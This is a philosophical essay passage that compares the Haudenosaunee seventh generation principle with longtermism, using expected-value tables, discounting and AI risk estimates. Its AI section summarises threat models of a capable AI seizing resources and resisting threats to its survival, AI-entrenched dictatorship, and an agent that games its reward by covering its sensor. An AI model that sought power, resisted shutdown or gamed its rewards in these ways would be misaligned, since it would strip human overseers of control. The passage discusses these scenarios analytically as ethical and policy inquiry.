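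The students also had no constituents to answer to. A politician who accepts a loss now for the sake of people in 2200 has to defend it to voters, and a Haudenosaunee chief has to defend it to his clan mother and his nation. The representative in the laboratory served for one short discussion, so the experiment doesn't show whether the effect would survive years of meetings in which the same person kept asking the others to give something up. The later groups were also living students who would collect real payments, and the choice concerned the next group, not the seventh.

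*The Long View* includes proposals for more permanent arrangements. In a chapter on institutional reform, Tyler John and MacAskill blame short-sighted government partly on uncertainty about the future and partly on electoral incentives. According to Cargill and John's introduction, the chapter proposes government research institutions, formal assessments of how policies will affect posterity, citizens' "futures assemblies", and legislative houses for future generations. A legislative house of this kind would be closer to Saijo's spokesperson than to the duty in Law 28, because it would make one chamber responsible for the unborn and leave the duties of the others unchanged.

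## Does the principle support longtermist conclusions about the far future and AI?

Someone can accept the seventh generation principle and still reject much of what longtermists recommend, mainly because longtermists look much further ahead. At twenty-five years per generation, seven generations span 175 years. Humans appeared about 300,000 years ago, MacAskill writes, so if they last a million years, as a typical mammal species does, they have another 700,000 years, or 28,000 generations, left.

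### How the horizon changes the ranking

Suppose a government must choose between two policies that cost the same, and that each generation's welfare counts as 1. Policy A makes life 1 per cent better for each of the next seven generations and has no effect after that, so it is worth 7 × 0.01 = 0.07. Policy B cuts the risk of imminent human extinction by 0.001 percentage points, or one in 100,000, but doesn't raise anyone's standard of living. B is worth 0.00007 over seven generations, a thousandth as much as A, but 0.28 over 28,000 generations, four times as much as A.

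The ranking reverses at 7,000 generations, or 175,000 years, which is close to one of the estimates longtermists use for how long humanity has left. Greaves and MacAskill (2021) say in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* that humanity has just over 200,000 years left if it lasts as long as a typical mammal species, and perhaps a billion years if it lasts as long as the Earth stays habitable.

| Horizon | Generations | Value of A | Value of B |
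|---|---|---|---|
| 175 years | 7 | 0.07 | 0.00007 |
| 200,000 years | 8,000 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| 700,000 years | 28,000 | 0.07 | 0.28 |
| 1 billion years | 40 million | 0.07 | 400 |

If "seven" is a figure of speech for all posterity, there is no cutoff and only the lower rows matter. Restarting the count with each generation helps B much less, because today's council would still be comparing 0.07 with 0.00007, and if humanity dies out, no later council will continue the count. But a chief who wants what the seventh generation would want has some reason to look further, because those people will have their own seventh generation to think about.

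The example treats every generation as equally large and equally well off, gives no extra weight to people nearer in time, and multiplies values by probabilities, even tiny ones. It also counts a generation that never exists as a loss of 1. Someone who thinks extinction is bad only for the people alive when it happens would value B at about 0.00001, however long the future might have been.

The weakest assumption is probably that humanity will survive the whole period if it escapes the immediate danger. MacAskill quotes Ord's estimate of a one in six chance of existential catastrophe in the next century. If all of that risk were extinction and it stayed the same every century, humanity could expect to last about 600 more years. B would then be worth about 0.00024, far less than A. For B to be worth more than A, the risk would soon have to fall below roughly one in 1,750 per century. Longtermists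 who call this an unusually dangerous time therefore also need to argue that the danger will pass.

*The Paradox of Doom* (2025) describes a related problem for people who care about their descendants. Having children can make up for one's own death but not for human extinction, so a higher risk of extinction makes long-term investments less attractive, including investments in preventing extinction.

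### Duties to descendants and concern for everyone

A Haudenosaunee chief's duty is to a particular people. Law 24, in a sentence Wood quotes, requires the chiefs' minds to be filled with "a yearning for the welfare of the people of the Confederacy". Strong longtermists are concerned with anyone who might ever exist. Greaves and MacAskill use "human" to include our descendants even if they are another species or conscious computer programs, as long as their moral status is at least comparable to ours. The scenarios they consider range from 10^14 future lives on Earth to 10^45 if digital minds spread across the Milky Way. Law 28 describes the unborn as having faces beneath the surface of the ground, and it would be a stretch to include digital minds in other solar systems among them.

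The longtermist conclusions the tradition could support depend on how many future lives are counted. Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate is 10^24, but someone guided by the Haudenosaunee texts should probably use their lowest estimate, 10^14, which covers only life on Earth. With that estimate, $100 saves 0.00003 lives in expectation if spent on finding the remaining large asteroids and 0.02 if spent on preventing pandemics, compared with 0.025 if spent on malaria nets. Of the examples here, only AI safety still beats the nets, at 100 lives per $100, and Greaves and MacAskill admit they have no hard quantitative evidence for the AI figure.

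Christopher MacDonald, a translator who wrote the Resilience essay on the principle and longtermism, thinks the two are opposed in spirit. He believes the Haudenosaunee thought about the seventh generation less to plan sustainable outcomes than to strengthen "bonds of kinship and connection" among people, their ancestors and their land. Longtermists, he says, multiply imaginary people by imaginary happiness and use the total to outweigh the suffering of people alive now. He is especially alarmed by a longtermist argument that, other things being equal, saving a life in a rich country matters more than saving one in a poor country because it does more for humanity's long-term prospects.

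MacDonald offers weak evidence for what the Haudenosaunee intended, since he cites no Haudenosaunee source and introduces part of his account with "I like to believe". But his moral objection doesn't depend on the history. If future people outnumber the living by thousands to one, a calculation that counts everyone equally can justify almost any sacrifice by the living. A chief who cares about the seventh generation because they are his people's descendants has no reason to make that calculation.

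MacAskill replies that longtermism doesn't require sacrificing the present to posterity, since people can care more about their contemporaries without ignoring their descendants. He adds that many of the best policies help both. Moving away from fossil fuels, for example, prevents deaths from air pollution now and climate damage later. This is a good defense of plain longtermism, but it is less convincing for strong longtermism, which puts the far future first when it conflicts with the present.

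A possible compromise is to count future people for less as family ties weaken. Most moral philosophers reject pure time preference, which means counting a benefit for less only because it comes later. Economists write its rate as δ. In *‘The only ethical argument for positive δ’?*, Mogensen argues that kinship can justify pure time preference. A man can care more about his wife than about a stranger without thinking the stranger has lower moral status. Similarly, people now alive may care most about their children's generation, less about their grandchildren's, and so on. Beard and Kaczmarek, in *Existential Risk, Astronomical Waste, and the Reasonableness of a Pure Time Preference*, also argue that we should care less about wellbeing the further in the future it is, partly because of special duties.

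Kinship limits how far the discount can go, because it only adds to the concern people owe to everyone. A distant descendant should therefore never count for less than a stranger alive today. At a constant discount rate of 1.5 per cent a year, one person now would count for as much as 1,710 descendants in 500 years. Anyone who accepted that would also have to value one of their own people above 1,710 living strangers. Mogensen thinks this is too much clan loyalty and suggests that a descendant's weight should never fall below 1/500.

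This weighting could support either policy. If the first seven generations have full weight and all later ones have 1/500, the 28,000 generations count as about 63. B is then worth about 0.0006, far less than A. Over a billion years, however, B would be worth about 0.8 and would beat A even at the lowest weight. Mogensen accepts this kind of result and says that people today may have to make very great sacrifices for the vast number of people who come later.

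Mogensen also extends the argument from families to the whole world. To a single nation, a foreigner in 2300 is no more a stranger than a foreigner today, so kinship gives no reason to prefer either. But when humanity decides something together, such as how to regulate AI, there are no outsiders, and the next generation are its own children. A global version of the seventh generation principle could work the same way, with humanity in place of the Confederacy.

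The opposite criticism is that seven generations is too short. MacDonald imagines a longtermist who complains that seven is "an artificially low number" and wants to start with the thousandth generation. This is satire, but it contains a serious point. If it makes no moral difference whether a child steps on MacAskill's broken glass next week or in a century, it is hard to see why it should matter whether she is in the seventh generation or the eighth. Kinship doesn't explain a sudden cutoff either, because it fades gradually. The number makes more sense as a practical limit on how far ahead a council can hope to see.

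### Can anyone know the effects?

Wood doubts that a council can see even seven generations ahead. He thinks the principle works only as a figure of speech, because the long-term consequences of most actions are "simply unknowable". He adds that even people who agree to look after future generations may not know whether to leave them a richer economy or more untapped resources. Americans enjoy their interstate highways because an earlier generation chose growth, and the seventh generation might regard leaving resources in the ground as negligence.

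Greaves and MacAskill consider a similar objection, that the expected effects of an action fade so quickly that the near future matters most. They agree that this is true of some decisions, but reply that the world can enter what they call a persistent state, in which it will probably remain for an extremely long time. Extinction is the clearest example, since humanity is very unlikely to evolve again. Another is lock-in, where a regime or set of values becomes more or less permanent. If people can change the odds of entering such a state, they don't need to predict everything that would happen afterwards.

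An astronomer who finds an asteroid on a collision course with Earth can help people in the year 5000 without knowing anything about their politics. By 2012 NASA's Spaceguard Survey had tracked more than 90 per cent of the near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre across, at a cost of $71 million. Wood could accept this example, since he says only that the consequences of *most* actions are unknowable, but it doesn't help a council decide about highways.

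Philosophers have recently developed a version of the objection that is harder to answer, which they call unawareness. In 1851, 175 years ago, nobody could have weighed a decision's effects on the risk of nuclear war, because nobody had thought of nuclear weapons. Possibilities that nobody has thought of today may also determine whether an action does more good than harm in the long run. It isn't safe to assume that the good and bad surprises cancel out. Even the value of preventing extinction is uncertain if the surviving civilisation might do terrible things.

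Greaves and MacAskill suggest that a society unsure which actions would help could pay for research into the question, or set up a fund and spend the money when a good opportunity appears. Both strategies seem sensible, but they also have unforeseen effects, and later governments may misuse the fund. Unforeseen effects are also a problem over seven generations, though a smaller one, because they have less time to accumulate.

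How much people can know about the distant effects of their actions may also depend on how they live. Guerrero (2022), in *Ethics in Place and Time*, makes this point in discussing Wub-e-ke-niew, a philosopher from Red Lake in Minnesota. Wub-e-ke-niew was Ahnishinahbæótjibway, not Haudenosaunee, and rejected the more familiar name Ojibwe for his people. He described families who had fished, gardened and made maple sugar in the same places for many centuries. Such families have a good idea of what their actions will do to the land because their ancestors did the same things there. They know much less about the effects of unprecedented actions, and Guerrero concludes that people should be cautious about dramatic breaks with precedent. On this view, a council could reasonably forecast the effects of a new fishing ground but not those of advanced AI, which would be a reason to go slowly with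 AI.

### From future people to AI

Longtermists worry about AI mainly because it might push the world into a bad persistent state, for example if people lose control of it. MacAskill compares humans in that situation to chimpanzees today, whose future depends on a more intelligent species. Greaves and MacAskill explain that an AI system far more capable than people might try to gain resources and prevent threats to its survival, whatever its final aims, and would probably succeed.

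The other possibility is that people use AI to entrench their own power. A dictator whose country built the most advanced AI first could use it to dominate the world, with an AI police force to prevent rebellions and an AI army that would never stage a coup. Before dying, he could hand control to an AI system with the same goals. Because software can be copied and doesn't age, Greaves and MacAskill think the regime could last as long as civilisation. Humanity could survive in either scenario, but enormous numbers of future people or digital minds might live under goals they would never have chosen.

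The seventh generation principle supports the first step of the longtermist argument, that the unborn matter to decisions today, and it makes looking after them part of a leader's job. It doesn't settle whether a larger future population would be better. But it presupposes that a seventh generation will exist, so a chief could reasonably regard extinction as the worst possible failure. An AI dictatorship would also seriously wrong the seventh generation, although the principle, read literally, doesn't cover the harm to later generations.

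The remaining steps are about technology and politics, and they need evidence that the Haudenosaunee constitution can't provide. Longtermists must show that people will build AI powerful enough to take over, that the AI would do so or people would use it to, and that work done now can make this less likely.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that longtermists have not shown that AI would try to take over. The usual argument is that power is useful for almost any goal, so AI systems with many different goals would seek it. Thorstad replies that an agent can find something useful without being willing to do anything to get it. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Longtermists would therefore have to show that AI systems would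 want power enough to accept the permanent disempowerment of humanity to get it.

Thorstad accepts that developers sometimes give AI systems the wrong goals. In one experiment, researchers rewarded an agent for reducing the number of dry tomato plants it could see, and it learned to put a bucket over its head instead of watering them. Thorstad thinks such failures are much less likely in systems that understand human instructions. When he asked GPT-4o, an older language model, whether it would give everyone cancer to speed up the search for a cure, it answered no and gave sensible moral reasons.

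This is a good objection to the view that a takeover is nearly inevitable. But a model's answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of what a far more capable system would do with real power, and a system can understand what people want without caring about it. Thorstad concludes only that the leading arguments fail to establish the claim. His argument also does little against the dictator scenario, where a human is the one seeking power.

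### AI risk on a seven-generation horizon

AI risk should concern people who aren't longtermists too, because a catastrophe in the next few decades would affect nearly all of the next seven generations. In the example, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth 7 × 0.01 = 0.07 over seven generations, the same as Policy A. A bigger cut would be better than Policy A, even without counting people thousands of years from now.

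Whether a cut of one percentage point is possible depends on how large the risk is. Shulman and Thornley collect several estimates in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*. In 2020 Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 10 per cent over the next century. In 2021 the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith put it above 10 per cent by 2070. The median machine learning researcher in a 2022 survey put the chance of extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment at 5 per cent. These figures are several years old in a fast-changing field, and Shulman and Thornley note that small changes in the wording of questions had implausible effects on the answers in an earlier survey. If the risk is 5 per cent, a one-point cut would remove a fifth of it. If the risk is only 0.1 per cent, the cautious figure Greaves and MacAskill use, no policy could cut it by one point.

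The comparison with malaria nets depends on the risk in the same way. Greaves and MacAskill guess that $1 billion of well-targeted spending would prevent at least 1 per cent of AI catastrophes. If the risk is 0.1 per cent, that would reduce it by 0.001 percentage points, the same amount as Policy B. At ten billion lives a century, about 17.5 billion people would live in the next 175 years. If a catastrophe came early enough to prevent nearly all of those lives, $100 would save about 0.0175 of a life, slightly less than the 0.025 saved by malaria nets. If the risk is 5 per cent, it would save about 0.9. Over 175 years, the case for AI safety therefore depends heavily on the evidence about AI. On Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate of future lives, AI safety spending would save more lives than malaria nets at either level of risk.

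Shulman and Thornley go further and argue that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes even if future generations don't matter. They combine Ord's estimates for AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war (5 per cent for the last), and get a 17 per cent chance over a century of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people. On these figures, the average American has about a 1 per cent risk of dying in such a catastrophe over the next decade, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

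They then apply the cost-benefit test that US agencies use for safety rules. They estimate that a set of measures costing less than $400 billion, including up to $10 billion for AI, would cut the risk over the decade by at least 0.1 percentage points and save 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million a life, discounted by 7 per cent a year for ten years, the benefit is $646 billion, of which about $517 billion goes to Americans already alive. The measures therefore pass the test, although the 0.1-point figure is a judgement rather than a measurement. If the true cut were below about 0.08 points, the benefit to people now alive would no longer cover the cost.

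A government could therefore accept this spending without being longtermist or following the seventh generation principle. But the discount rates in the test conflict sharply with that principle. At 7 per cent a year, a benefit in 175 years counts for less than a hundred-thousandth of its value, and even at 3 per cent it counts for less than a hundredth. The difference matters most for projects that do little for people alive today, such as the refuges Shulman and Thornley describe, where survivors of a catastrophe could begin to rebuild civilisation. They think governments should spend only as much on refuges as citizens are willing to pay. A council acting for the seventh generation would have a stronger reason to build them, because the people who depended on them might well be its members' descendants.
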